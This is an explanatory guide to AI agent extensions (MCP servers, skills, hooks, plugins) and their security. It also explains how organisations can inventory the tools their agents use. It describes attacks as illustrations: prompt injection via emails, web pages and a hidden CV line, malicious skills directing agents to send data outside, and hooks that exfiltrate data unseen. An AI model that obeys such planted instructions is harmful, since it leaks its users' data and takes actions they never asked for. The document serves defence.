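# Plugins, skills and tool access in AI agents: what each one adds and how to limit it

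## What tools, skills and plugins are

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on the results. A tool is a named function that the model can have the software run, such as searching a folder of files or sending an email. Without tools, a language model can only produce text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the user then gets a list of steps (open the calendar, find the document, send the email) and has to carry them out by hand. With tools, the software can carry out those steps for the user.

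People add to an agent's abilities by installing skills, plugins and MCP servers, or by connecting it to a service such as a mailbox. These additions are called extensions. An agent's tool surface is everything it can read or do through the tools and extensions enabled in a session. Much of agent security therefore depends on which tools and extensions people have enabled.

### One request through an agent

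Suppose a user asks an agent for the weather in New York, and the agent has one tool, `get_weather`. This example comes from *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that programs use to offer tools to agents. The agent's software starts with a list of the available tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's inputs, in this case a city name or zip code. The software sends the list to the model along with the user's question.

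The model cannot look anything up itself, so it writes a short structured request, containing the tool's name and the input "New York", and then stops. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." The software reads the request, runs the function and gets back a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy). It then sends the model the whole conversation again, with the request and the result added at the end. The model either answers the user or requests another tool, and the software repeats the process for as long as the replies end in a tool request.

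Bigger jobs repeat the same loop more times. In the Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers*, a user asks for a holiday in Barcelona, and the agent searches flights, checks the forecast, books a hotel, puts the dates in the calendar and sends an email. The tools belong to three servers, and the model chooses each call based on what the earlier ones returned. After making the request, the user only has to approve some of the steps.

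Because the software stands between the model's request and the action, it can refuse a call, log it, or ask the user first. Under the MCP specification, there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a call. This is a weaker requirement than "must", and the protocol leaves the design of the approval screen to whoever builds the application. The customer's own software has less visibility into some tools. Anthropic runs web search and a few others on its own servers, and several searches may happen before anything comes back to the application, which usually receives a record of calls that have already run.

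### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

The weather report came back as text. In Anthropic's format, a tool result goes in a labelled block inside a user message, the same kind of message that carries the user's question. The model receives the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the question and the result as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and it works by predicting the next token. The label helps, but nothing in this process forces the model to treat the result as information rather than instructions.

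*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes in advance which part is the command, so the database engine never executes the rest, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent because it has no separate channel for commands.

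Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The name dates from 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reports an experiment by Riley Goodside, who asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. In that experiment, the user typed the hostile text. Indirect injection is more worrying with agents, because an attacker with no access to the system can leave text where the agent will later read it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

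Developers can make prompt injection harder by scanning for attempts, training models to prioritise real instructions, and marking outside material more clearly as data. Models also don't follow every planted instruction. But David C regards all these measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, took much the same view in a March 2026 article on the security of Agent Skills, which says that filters are not a definitive solution. Its view carries some weight because it develops such filters itself.

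If some injections will succeed, it matters what the attacker can then do. For a system that calls tools, David C equates the impact with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. An attacker who takes over an agent with only `get_weather` can only get a weather report. The Barcelona agent, running the same model, would give the attacker a mailbox, a calendar and a way to make bookings.

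### The parts and their names

The vocabulary is young and products use it loosely, so it is worth fixing the terms.

An MCP server is a program that provides tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. A Slack server, for instance, lets an agent work with a team's chat messages. One server commonly provides several tools, so adding one can give an agent a dozen new abilities. The server can run on a remote machine or on the user's own laptop.

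A connector is an MCP server or similar link to an outside service that a user switches on in an AI product. For example, a user enables a connector by linking a Google Drive account in an assistant's settings so that the assistant can search the documents there. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification instead applies the word to the component inside the AI application that communicates with a server, rather than to the server itself.

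A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* uses a skill for PDF forms as its example. Claude could already understand PDFs but was poor at filling them in, so the skill supplies written directions and a small program that lists a form's fields. Anthropic compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. The risk is that an agent, like a new employee, tends to believe the guide it is given.

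A hook is a command that the agent software runs at a set event, without the model choosing to run it. Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, the technical documentation for extending the coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of a hook that reformats code each time the agent edits a file. It lists more than thirty events that can trigger a hook, including one just before a tool call, when the hook can block the call. Hooks can come with an extension, but a security team can also use them to limit what the agent does.

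In Claude Code, a plugin is an installable bundle that can hold skills, MCP servers, hooks and other components. A sales team's plugin might contain a server that queries the customer database, a skill for writing up calls, and a hook that logs each query. Installing the plugin adds all three at once. A marketplace is a catalogue from which people install skills or plugins, like a phone's app store. A programmer who wants Claude Code to handle Python better can search the official marketplace for a plugin that connects it to a Python code checker.

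### Attack surface and the three sources of harm

In security, a system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could get something into or out of it. An agent's tool surface only partly overlaps with its attack surface. A calculator tool enlarges the tool surface but gives an attacker almost nothing. A tool that reads web pages enlarges both, because anyone can write a web page, and a tool that sends email adds a way to get data out. The danger also depends on which capabilities an agent combines. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

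An extension can harm its user in three ways. One is that its author built it to do damage. When Anthropic introduced skills, it warned that a malicious one could direct Claude to send data out or take unintended actions. A skill's scripts may also be malware, and Red Hat points out that scripts run with the agent's permissions, which are often the user's. A malicious skill can also arrive inside a software project the user downloads, without the user installing it. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for companies that build agents, advises loading such skills only once the user has marked the folder as trusted, because instructions in a stranger's project could otherwise reach the agent unnoticed.

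Hostile content can also steer an extension that works exactly as its author promised. For example, an attacker might send an email with instructions buried in it. When the agent reads the inbox, the model follows them and uses the email connector to forward something it should not. Reviewing the connector's code would not reveal the problem, because the code has no flaw. An extension with an ordinary programming bug falls between this case and a malicious extension, because its author meant well but an attacker can exploit the bug.

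The model may also make a mistake without any attacker involved. For example, a user asks the agent to clear duplicate files out of a shared drive, and it deletes the current version of a contract and keeps the draft. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) already listed "mistaken or misaligned actions" by the model among the risks of connecting it to outside services, alongside prompt injection and fraudulent email.

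A malicious extension, instructions planted in content the agent reads, and the model's own mistakes can all look the same in a log, for example as a valid call to a legitimate tool that sent an email nobody asked for. They need different defences. Vetting an extension before installation works against malicious authors but does little about hostile content that arrives a month later. Filters for planted instructions don't catch mistakes the model makes on its own. Limits on what the tools can do cap the damage in all three cases. Red Hat makes this point about permission limits and isolation, which reduce the risk from unintended behaviour as well as from attackers.

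### A short history

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, with Expedia, Slack, Zapier and others among the first companies to build them. Each plugin was an outside web service with a manifest, a file describing what the service did and how to call it. ChatGPT added the documentation of the enabled plugins to the conversation for the model to read. OpenAI hosted two plugins itself and limited both as a precaution. The web browser could retrieve pages but not submit forms, and the code interpreter had no internet access. OpenAI also predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to models. Its competitor Anthropic released one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), on 25 November 2024, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Anthropic, 2024) argued that every new data source needed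 its own custom integration, which a common protocol would make unnecessary. Willison (2024), also titled *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, reported on launch day that in the first working version, Anthropic's desktop app started the servers as processes and exchanged messages with them.

Agent Skills followed on 16 October 2025, by Red Hat's dating. On 18 December Anthropic published the format as an open standard, which several other agent products have since adopted. MCP also spread well beyond its inventor. When a new version of the specification came out in July 2026, its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare publicly supported the announcement. Automated systems account for many downloads of such kits, so this is not a count of users. With standards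 available for both tools and instructions, bundling them was an obvious step. Claude Code's plugins do this and add hooks and background processes.

The meaning of "plugin" has changed within a few years, and both the old and new meanings are still in use. A ChatGPT plugin in 2023 was a description of a service that ran on somebody else's computers, while a Claude Code plugin is a directory of files, some of which may run on the user's own machine. Advice written for one can be badly wrong for the other, so an organisation that writes a rule about "plugins" has to name the product. In Claude Code, a user can also add an MCP server without a plugin, and a rule that covered only plugins would miss it.

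## What each kind of extension adds to an agent's reach

Skills, MCP servers, hooks and plugins extend an agent in different ways. Some add text to the model's context, which is everything the model receives before it writes its next reply. Others add programs that run on the user's machine whether or not the model calls them, and one plugin can do both. Pluto Security, a vendor, argues that using these terms loosely is itself a security problem, because the extensions have different trust models. To classify an extension, it helps to know what text it adds to the context, what code it runs, when that code runs, and with whose authority.

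### Skills load in stages

Agent Skills sets out a three-stage scheme for loading skills. The software first gives the model only the name and description of each skill, roughly 50 to 100 tokens apiece. When a task seems to match a description, the model loads the full SKILL.md, which authors should keep under 5,000 tokens. Other files in the skill's folder load only if the instructions refer to them. An agent with twenty skills therefore loads 1,000 to 2,000 tokens at the start, whereas twenty full sets of instructions could take up to 100,000.

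Anthropic describes a session with the PDF skill from the previous section, in which Claude sees the skill's description, uses a command-line tool to read SKILL.md, and then chooses to read a second file about filling in forms. Claude can run the skill's form-field script without loading either the script or the PDF into its context. This saves tokens, and the script gives the same result each time. However, the model can also run code it has never read, so a transcript of the model's context may show very little of what the script did.

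The model usually decides from the short description alone whether to load the rest of a skill. An author who writes a very broad description can therefore get the skill's instructions into conversations that have little to do with its purpose. Users can also load a skill by typing its name. In Claude Code, an author can make this the only way to load a skill, which keeps even the description out of the context until a user types the command. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the Claude Code documentation, recommends this for jobs such as deploying software or sending a Slack message, where the user should choose the moment.

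Once a skill is loaded, its instructions stay in the conversation for the rest of the session. When the conversation grows too long, Claude Code summarises it to free up space, then reattaches the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, up to 25,000 tokens altogether. Without this, an agent could lose its checklist halfway through a job and do the job badly, with no error message to alert anyone. However, reattaching skills also preserves any harmful instructions they contain.

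The set of available skills can also change during a session. Claude Code detects edits to SKILL.md files without a restart. When the agent first reads or edits a file in a project's subfolder, Claude Code adds any skills that subfolder contains, so a list the user checked earlier may be incomplete.

Claude Code extends the skill format so that the instructions file can itself run commands. An author can put a shell command on a line of SKILL.md, and Claude Code runs it and replaces the line with the output before the model sees the skill, so the model doesn't decide whether to run it. Anthropic uses this to insert a programmer's latest changes into a skill that summarises them. A Claude Code skill can also contain hooks that are active while it is in use. Embedded commands don't work in claude.ai chat or through Anthropic's API, where they are only text.

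### How instructions redirect existing permissions

A skill that contains only instructions adds no tools and holds no credentials, so installing it doesn't change the agent's list of permissions. According to an answer on the forum of LangChain, a framework for building agents (*How to designate certain steps in a skill*), such a skill doesn't execute anything itself. The agent reads it and later makes ordinary tool calls, so a developer who wants a person to approve a risky step has to attach the approval to the tool.

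The agent may use those permissions very differently, though. Suppose an agent can search a company's documents and send email, and someone installs a skill for preparing board papers. If SKILL.md tells the agent to send each draft to an outside address for formatting, the agent already has every permission it needs, and the user may even expect an email to go out. Developers can train a model to distrust instructions it finds in a web page, but not those in a skill, because a skill only works if the agent follows its instructions. A rule that limits email to company addresses would stop the agent from sending the draft outside, whatever instructions the skill contained.

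*When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies*, from the security vendor SentinelOne, describes a version of this problem for programmers. Agents such as Claude Code routinely install packages of other people's code that a program relies on, and a skill from a marketplace can give the agent instructions for managing them. The skill's author thereby gains influence over whose code ends up in the user's software, without any change to the agent's permissions. A check on the packages themselves, such as an allowlist, is more likely to catch this than a review of what the agent may do.

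A skill can do more harm when the agent has a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Without a shell or some other way to run code, the board-papers skill can only misuse document search and email, and the agent can't run any script in the skill's folder. With a shell, the skill can direct the agent to do almost anything the user could do at the keyboard. GitHub says its terminal coding agent, Copilot CLI, has approval prompts because shell commands run with the user's account and can install packages, delete files, push code or make network requests.

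A shell also makes it less important whether a skill includes scripts. The model can write a script from plain English instructions and run it, so an instruction-only skill can have the same reach as one that includes code. The difference matters more to the reviewer, who can scan an included script with existing tools before anyone installs the skill, but can't scan code the model hasn't written yet.

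### Approving tools in advance

A skill can list tools in the `allowed-tools` field at the top of SKILL.md. The agent may use these tools without asking the user first. Despite its name, the field does not restrict the agent to the listed tools. Willison (2025) quotes a caution in the Agent Skills specification that the field is experimental and that support for it may vary between agents. He liked how short the specification is but found it "quite heavily under-specified", citing this field as one example.

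In Claude Code, the approval lets the agent call the listed tools without a prompt from when the user or the model invokes the skill until the user sends the next message. Anthropic says every other tool remains available under the user's existing permission settings. The skill's instructions remain in effect after the approval ends, so an agent still following them two messages later may have to ask again. An author who wants to remove tools has to use a different field, `disallowed-tools`, which also stops applying at the next message.

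How much the field approves depends on how the author writes the rule, and two of Anthropic's own examples differ greatly. One skill draws a chart, and its rule approves a single script in the skill's folder. Another draws a map of a codebase, and its rule approves any command that begins with `python3`. The second skill also needs only one script, but its rule covers any Python program, including one that reads or deletes files or opens a network connection. The example isn't malicious, but a user who read only the skill's description wouldn't know how much it approves.

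Claude Code applies a project skill's `allowed-tools` only after the user accepts a dialog saying that they trust the folder. Anthropic advises reviewing the project's skills first, since a skill can give itself broad access to tools. A user who clicks through the dialog to start work may not realise that accepting it also covers tool approvals.

Other products treat the field differently, or treat less of it:

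- Skills that people upload to claude.ai or through Anthropic's API can include `allowed-tools` but not `disallowed-tools`, which makes the upload fail. An author can therefore carry the field that loosens control from one product to another, but has to remove the one that tightens it.
- The LangChain forum answer treats the field as a signal of which tools a skill expects to use. It still recommends approval on the tools themselves as the main control.
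- Copilot CLI has a list of allowed tools too, and GitHub's *Command-line commands* includes a command that resets it. This is a record of what the user has approved, which makes it a different thing from the skill's field with a confusingly similar name.

Even within Claude Code, the behaviour has changed between versions. The chart skill's rule uses a placeholder for the skill's own folder, which older versions didn't fill in, so the rule never matched and the user still got a permission prompt. An organisation that wants to know what `allowed-tools` does in its own product should probably test it with a skill that lists one harmless tool. It shouldn't rely on the field to restrict an agent.

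### What an MCP server adds

An MCP server adds text written by its author to the model's context, even before anyone uses its tools. In the simplest design, every request includes the name, description and input schema of every tool, so a server with thirty tools adds thirty entries even if the model never calls one. Claude Code reduces this text with tool search, which lets the model look up the author's definitions as it needs them. Anthropic's *Plugins overview* says that how much text a plugin's servers add to each turn depends on tool search.

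It matters who writes a tool's description because the model relies on it to decide which tool to call and what to put in each field. An honest author might describe a tool as the best source for questions about orders, which will lead the model to favour it. The description can also carry a dishonest author's instructions about something unrelated, including another server's tools. The model has already read the description by the time the software asks for approval to call a tool. A reviewer should therefore read the complete definitions as the model receives them, including the notes on individual inputs, rather than rely on a listing page's summary.

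A server also adds code. If the server is local, the agent's software runs that code on the user's machine. Anthropic's technical reference for plugins gives two examples. In one, the server's program is in the plugin's folder. In the other, Claude Code starts the server with `npx`, a command that can download a JavaScript package and run it. A reviewer who opened the second plugin's folder would find the package's name but not its code.

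A local server runs with the user's permissions unless something confines it, so it can do more than its list of tools suggests. If a server's only tool looks up words in a dictionary, the model can use it only to get definitions, but the program behind the tool may still be able to open the user's documents. Finding out what the program can reach requires examining the program itself and the account it runs under.

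A remote server runs its code on the publisher's machines. The publisher gets no direct access to the user's disk, but does receive whatever the agent puts into its calls, which could include a passage from a confidential file. Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it doesn't security-audit or manage any MCP server, so the user is still trusting the publisher.

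Servers also hold credentials. A Claude Code plugin can prompt the user for an access token when the user enables it and pass the token to its server. Claude Code keeps values marked as sensitive in the system's credential store where it can, and Anthropic specifies that it replaces these values with a placeholder in the text of a skill. This is a sensible precaution against a token leaking into the conversation, but the model can still use the token through the server's tools. If the token permits deletion and the server offers a tool that deletes, anyone who can steer the model can delete things. The server is an ordinary program, so it can also use the token without the model.

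The agent's software can log each call to a server, with the inputs and the result. Only the operator of a remote server can log what that server does afterwards.

### What a hook adds

A hook runs without the model choosing to run it. According to Anthropic, a hook in Claude Code can run a shell command, send data about the event to a web address, call a tool on an MCP server, ask a language model a question, or start an agent with its own tools.

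Some events fire at sensitive moments, such as when the user submits a message and the model has not yet processed it. A company could legitimately attach a hook to this event to send a record to its own audit system, but a malicious plugin could include the same kind of hook with a different address. The transfer would not appear in the conversation as a tool call, so a reviewer who read only the agent's calls would miss it. Reading the hook's configuration before installation would reveal the address, and a network rule that blocks unknown destinations would stop the data from being sent there.

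A hook needs no space in the model's context, but it can still influence the model. When Claude Code's automatic mode denies a tool call, a hook can tell the model that it may try the call again. A user who installs a plugin with such a hook lets the plugin's author take part in the permission process.

### What a plugin installs

A Claude Code plugin can contain all of the extensions above. Kapner (2026) warns in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, a guide for Red Hat, that installing a plugin gives third-party code full access to the user's terminal, local files and environment variables. Environment variables are named values that programs read when they start, and developers often keep passwords in them. Anthropic also states in its *Plugins overview* that when a plugin runs something, "it runs as you".

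Most of the components beyond skills, hooks and MCP servers are ways to run a program or to put text in front of the model:

- **Subagents.** A subagent is a separate run of the agent with its own instructions, to which the main agent can hand a task. The plugin provides the instructions. For security reasons, Claude Code doesn't let these definitions include hooks, MCP servers or a permission mode of their own. The precaution is a narrow one, because the plugin can still supply hooks and MCP servers directly.
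- **Language servers.** These programs analyse source code and report errors, as they do in a programmer's editor. The plugin contains only the configuration, and the user installs the program separately. By default, its error reports go into the model's context after each edit.
- **Monitors.** A monitor is a shell command that runs in the background, outside any sandbox, for as long as the session lasts. Claude Code passes each line of its output to the model.
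- **Executables.** Anthropic also documents a folder called `bin`. While the plugin is enabled, Claude Code adds the programs in that folder to the places where the agent's shell looks for commands, so the agent can run them by name.

One of Anthropic's example plugin monitors watches an application's error log so that the agent can react when something breaks. Error logs often contain text that outsiders typed into the application, such as a search term. The monitor delivers that text to the model without a tool call, and so without any approval prompt that a tool call would trigger. Disabling the plugin mid-session doesn't stop a monitor that is already running, so the user has to end the session to stop it.

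A plugin can also declare a channel, which uses one of the plugin's MCP servers to feed messages from a service such as Telegram into the conversation as they arrive. The risk depends on who can post to the channel.

One click can add several kinds of extension at once. For example, a developer might enable a deployment plugin that contains a skill, an MCP server for the hosting company, a monitor that checks on each release, and a hook. Claude Code prompts for the hosting company's token. Once the plugin has loaded, the server and monitor start automatically, the hook runs after every edit, and the skill's description is in the context on every turn, even in sessions where the developer deploys nothing. By default, the developer installs the plugin for their user account, so this happens in every project on the computer.

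The click may enable more than one plugin, because Claude Code also turns on any other plugins that the author lists as required, even if their own authors set them to be off by default. By default, a plugin's entry in the marketplace catalogue can also add skills and subagents to those in the plugin's manifest, and it can replace the plugin's hooks for a given event. Anthropic documents these rules for people who run marketplaces, but they matter just as much to reviewers. A reviewer who reads every file in the author's repository but skips the catalogue entry may approve something other than what loads.

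Before installation, Claude Code shows an estimate of how much context a plugin will use, at least for plugins in Anthropic's official marketplace. The estimate is a poor guide to what the plugin can access, since a plugin with a single hook may use no context and still run a program after every edit.

Where a plugin is installed also affects what it can do. People can put a plugin in a skills folder without using a marketplace. If the folder belongs to a project, Claude Code waits for the user to trust the project, prompts them about each MCP server separately, and doesn't load monitors. Anthropic's reason is that this content comes from the repository rather than from the user. None of these restrictions apply if the user copies the same folder into their personal skills directory. The format also works on claude.ai and in Cowork, another Anthropic product, but a different set of components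 loads there.

Copilot CLI plugins are much closer to Claude Code plugins than to the ChatGPT plugins of 2023. *GitHub Copilot CLI*, an unofficial copy of GitHub's documentation index, describes them as installable packages of agents, skills, hooks and integrations. The *Copilot CLI Handbook*, also unofficial, mentions a command that shows what a session has loaded, including MCP servers, skills, subagents, plugins, language servers and hooks. An organisation that uses both Copilot CLI and Claude Code can write most of its rules for components such as hooks or local MCP servers, and then check how each product packages them.

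### The four kinds compared

Logs cover these extensions unevenly. A product with a special tool for loading skills can record each use, but if the model opens SKILL.md directly, the log shows an ordinary file read, and someone has to recognise the file name to tell that a skill was loaded. Hooks and monitors run outside the model's tool calls, so the computer's process and network logs are the more reliable record of them.

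An extension can change after its approval, and how soon the change takes effect depends on the kind of extension. In Claude Code, an edited skill can take effect within the current session, but hooks and servers from an updated plugin generally keep running the old version until the user reloads.

| | Skill | MCP server | Hook | Plugin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Text in the model's context** | Name and description from the start, full instructions once loaded, other files on demand | Tool names, descriptions and input schemas, at the start or through tool search; results after each call | None required, though some hooks send text to the model | Descriptions of its skills and subagents on every turn, plus text from its servers and monitors |
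| **Code that runs** | None if it has only instructions and the agent has no way to run code; otherwise scripts, code the model writes and, in Claude Code, embedded commands | The server's program, on the user's machine or the publisher's | A command, web request, tool call, model call or agent, at a set event | Any of these, plus language servers, monitors and executables |
| **Authority** | The agent's existing permissions, which with a shell can mean the user's whole account | The credentials it holds, and the user's account if it runs locally | The user's account for shell commands; the server's credentials for MCP calls | The user's account, plus any credentials the user enters |
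| **What an organisation can log** | The loading of the skill and the tool calls that follow | Calls, inputs and results; the server's later actions only at the server | Processes and network traffic on the machine | Which plugins people have enabled, then each component separately |
| **How updates arrive** | Someone edits the files or updates the plugin that contains them | The publisher changes a remote server at any time; a local server changes with its program | Someone edits the settings or updates the plugin | Through the marketplace, or through edits to a local folder |

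## Listing every tool an organisation's agents can use

An organisation can only vet or remove the extensions it knows about. According to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, anyone running Claude Code can connect any MCP server by default. Unless an administrator has changed this, the only record of a new server may be a few lines in a file on one person's laptop.

To build a list, an organisation finds its agents, collects their configuration, looks up the access that connected services have granted them, and compares the results with logs of actual tool calls. It needs all four steps because each one misses things that the others reveal.

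### How much goes unlisted

The available estimates come from companies that sell security or management software, and they count different things. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* covers an August 2026 report by the vendor Reco. Reco found that IT departments had no oversight of 80% of AI tools, although organisations had authorised 79% of their online software overall. It used data from its own platform, an analysis of 500 MCP servers from npm (a public registry of JavaScript packages) and a database of known vulnerabilities. Reco counts browser extensions as well as MCP servers among AI tools, so the 80% isn't the share of MCP servers that lack approval.

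In February 2026 Gravitee surveyed 750 technology leaders at US and UK companies. Zuplo's *Shadow MCP* reports that only 14.4% of respondents said all their new agents went live with full security and IT approval. According to the survey, nobody actively monitors or secures 47% of deployed agents. These figures cover agents rather than extensions, and respondents could only report agents they knew about.

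Monitoring network traffic avoids that problem. dope.security's *MCP Servers Are the New Shadow IT* identified 56 domains serving MCP traffic to the vendor's customers, with more than 100 people using Atlassian's server alone. But traffic doesn't show whether anyone approved a connection, so some of this "shadow IT" may have been approved. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports Noma Security's claim that a typical enterprise has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents. Noma chose the risk categories, and its total can also include tools that the IT department approved.

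None of these figures gives the share of installed MCP servers or skills that nobody approved, but Reco's and Gravitee's suggest that a first inventory will find many tools the IT department hasn't seen.

### Why each row is a tool and its credential

A list of product names wouldn't show what each tool is able to do, though it would be quicker to compile. DBHub, for example, is an MCP server that lets an agent query a database. Anthropic recommends connecting it as a read-only database user so that the agent's queries can't modify anything. If a developer connects it with an administrator's login instead, it may be able to change or delete records, but the list would still show only "DBHub".

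Server names are even less reliable, because in Claude Code the user picks the name. Anthropic warns that a user can call any server `github`, so the list should identify a server by its web address or by the exact command that starts it.

Two organisations can also have different tools from the same connector, because administrators can block individual tools on claude.ai connectors. A list with a row for each tool and the credential it uses shows these differences.

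### Finding the agents

Device management software, which IT departments use to administer company computers, can list the machines that have Claude Code or another agent installed. It won't find agents on personal devices or agents that run elsewhere, such as Claude Code sessions in the cloud. These include Claude Tag sessions, which people start by tagging Claude in Slack. The admin consoles of AI products show who has a company account, but not which employees have opened personal accounts.

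Network logs can reveal undeclared agents, because many remote MCP servers have recognisable addresses. The logs are much less useful for local servers, which exchange messages with the agent on the same machine. Traffic from cloud sessions may never cross the company's network.

Developers may also have built agents as scripts on company servers. To find them, an organisation can search its repositories for code that calls a model and check who holds API keys from model providers.

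*Shadow AI*, a set of slides from the MCP Dev Summit, recommends first reviewing programs such as Cursor, Claude Code and Codex for servers and skills that the user didn't install, then scanning every machine in the organisation and classifying what is found as managed or shadow. This is practitioners' advice, not official guidance, but the order is workable.

### Collecting the configuration

Claude Code reads MCP servers from several places, and Anthropic documents where each one is:

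- `~/.claude.json`, in the user's home folder, holds the servers that a user has added for one project or for all of them.
- `.mcp.json`, in a project's main folder, holds the servers that everyone on the project shares, and teams usually keep it in the project's repository.
- Each plugin defines its servers in its own `.mcp.json` or `plugin.json`.
- Administrators can provide servers through a file called `managed-mcp.json` or through managed settings.

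Reading the configuration files is better than running `claude mcp list` once on each laptop, because an MCP server added for one project doesn't appear when the command is run in another. Skills folders and hook settings have to be searched separately.

A server in a repository's `.mcp.json` may not be in use, because in an interactive session Claude Code asks the user before connecting to it. When a script runs Claude Code with no person present, Claude Code loads the server without asking. If automated jobs run in a repository, the list should count its servers as enabled.

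Even a complete set of files may not show every server and tool in use. A server's address can contain a variable that Claude Code fills in from the user's environment, so one shared file may connect two people to different servers. A user can also name a server on the command line when starting a session, without adding it to any of these files. The files name the servers but not their tools, so someone has to connect to each server and request its tool list. That list needs a date, because a server can change its tools during a session. The agent's built-in tools, such as those for editing files or running commands, need rows too.

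Device management also stores the policy that an administrator has deployed. This shows what the organisation provides or forbids on its machines, but not what users have added. Some sessions don't follow that policy. Anthropic notes that sessions in its hosted cloud environments and Cowork sessions that run on its virtual machines don't read settings from the user's device.

### Connectors that configuration files miss

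When someone signs in to Claude Code with a claude.ai account, their claude.ai connectors become available automatically. Claude Code fetches them from claude.ai, so a script that collects server definitions from the user's laptop won't find them. If the user turns off a connector for one project, Claude Code writes its name to `~/.claude.json`. The file can therefore list a disabled connector while omitting the ones that are still on.

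The tools available to an agent also depend on how the user logs in. Claude Code loads connectors only when the user has signed in with a claude.ai subscription and no API key is active. The same person on the same laptop can therefore gain or lose access to a connected mailbox by switching login methods.

For sessions on the user's machine, Claude's desktop app registers the connectors inside its own process, and Anthropic says no MCP setting or `managed-mcp.json` file affects them. An administrator might deploy that file to give every user the same fixed set of servers, see only those servers in the terminal, and conclude that the list is complete, when the desktop app could still offer Slack or Gmail.

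An organisation can fill the gap in its list from the files by adding the connectors shown in the claude.ai admin console. Only administrators can add connectors on Team and Enterprise plans, so the console is a good source, but it won't show servers that users have added to Claude Code themselves. A connector may be available to everyone before anyone has signed in to it, so the list should record who has linked an account.

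### Listing access grants

Many connectors use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The connected service issues a token with a set of permissions, called scopes, and keeps a record of the grant. An administrator of the company's email or file storage can often see these grants in that service's console. They can reveal an agent that the earlier searches missed, and they show the token's actual permissions, which may differ from those in the extension's description.

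In Claude Code, a developer can set which scopes (permissions) are requested when a user logs in to an MCP server. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's documentation, the server determines them. A user who wanted an agent to read a calendar may therefore have approved permission to edit it as well.

An access grant can also remain valid after the extension that used it disappears from the configuration. When a user removes a remote server, Claude Code deletes its stored tokens but doesn't revoke them at the service that issued them. Running `claude mcp logout` before removing the server revokes the tokens if the service supports revocation.

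OAuth records don't cover every credential, however. The security vendor Astrix analysed 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 88% needed credentials, but only 8.5% used OAuth, while 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens (cited in Doerrfeld, 2026, *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities*). Astrix counted published software rather than servers in use, so the proportions inside a company may be quite different. Still, an organisation that checks only OAuth grants could miss many credentials, so it also needs to check the connected services for API keys, and users' machines for keys in configuration files and environment variables.

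### Comparing the list with actual calls

Claude Code can export a record of its activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to a monitoring system. An administrator turns this on in managed settings and chooses where the data goes. Anthropic documents dozens of events, of which six are especially useful for an inventory:

| Event | What it records | What the default settings hide |
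| --- | --- | --- |
| `plugin_loaded` | Each enabled plugin at the start of a session, and whether it has hooks or MCP servers | Names of plugins from outside the official marketplace |
| `hook_registered` | Each configured hook at the start of a session | The name of the third-party plugin that supplied it |
| `mcp_server_connection` | A server connecting, disconnecting or failing to connect | The server's name |
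| `skill_activated` | The use of a skill, and whether the user or the model started it | Names of users' own and third-party skills |
| `tool_decision` | The acceptance or rejection of a tool call | Names of tools from servers the user configured |
| `tool_result` | A finished call, with its duration and success or failure | The same tool names, and the call's inputs |

With the default settings, an administrator might see only that an employee called `mcp_tool` forty times, a generic name that is of little use for an inventory. Setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` adds the tools' real names. It also adds shell commands and the inputs to each call, which may contain customers' details or passwords, so Anthropic advises using it only if the organisation has approved its log system to hold such material. The default settings are enough to count plugins, because each plugin's record includes a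 code that stays the same across machines.

If the logs show calls to a server that isn't on the list, one of the earlier searches missed it. If the list has a tool that no one has called for months, the organisation should ask its owner to justify keeping it. Rejected calls need a separate check, since they appear under `tool_decision` but never under `tool_result`.

The export has gaps of its own:

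- Cowork has separate monitoring settings. Anthropic includes server and tool names in Cowork's tool events, but the administrator has to turn on that export too.
- Claude Tag sessions in a channel use the organisation's shared identity, so the log doesn't reliably show who asked for an action.
- When Claude Code runs on a direct API key, the log identifies the installation and the session but not the person, unless the administrator adds a name.
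- A project's settings can turn off the export of events unless managed settings or the user's own environment fix that option.

A skill's effects are hard to trace even with full logging. According to Help Net Security's summary of Noma's analysis, defenders can see a skill load but can only guess which later actions its instructions caused. For example, an email sent five minutes after a skill loads may be unrelated to it.

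### What to record for each tool

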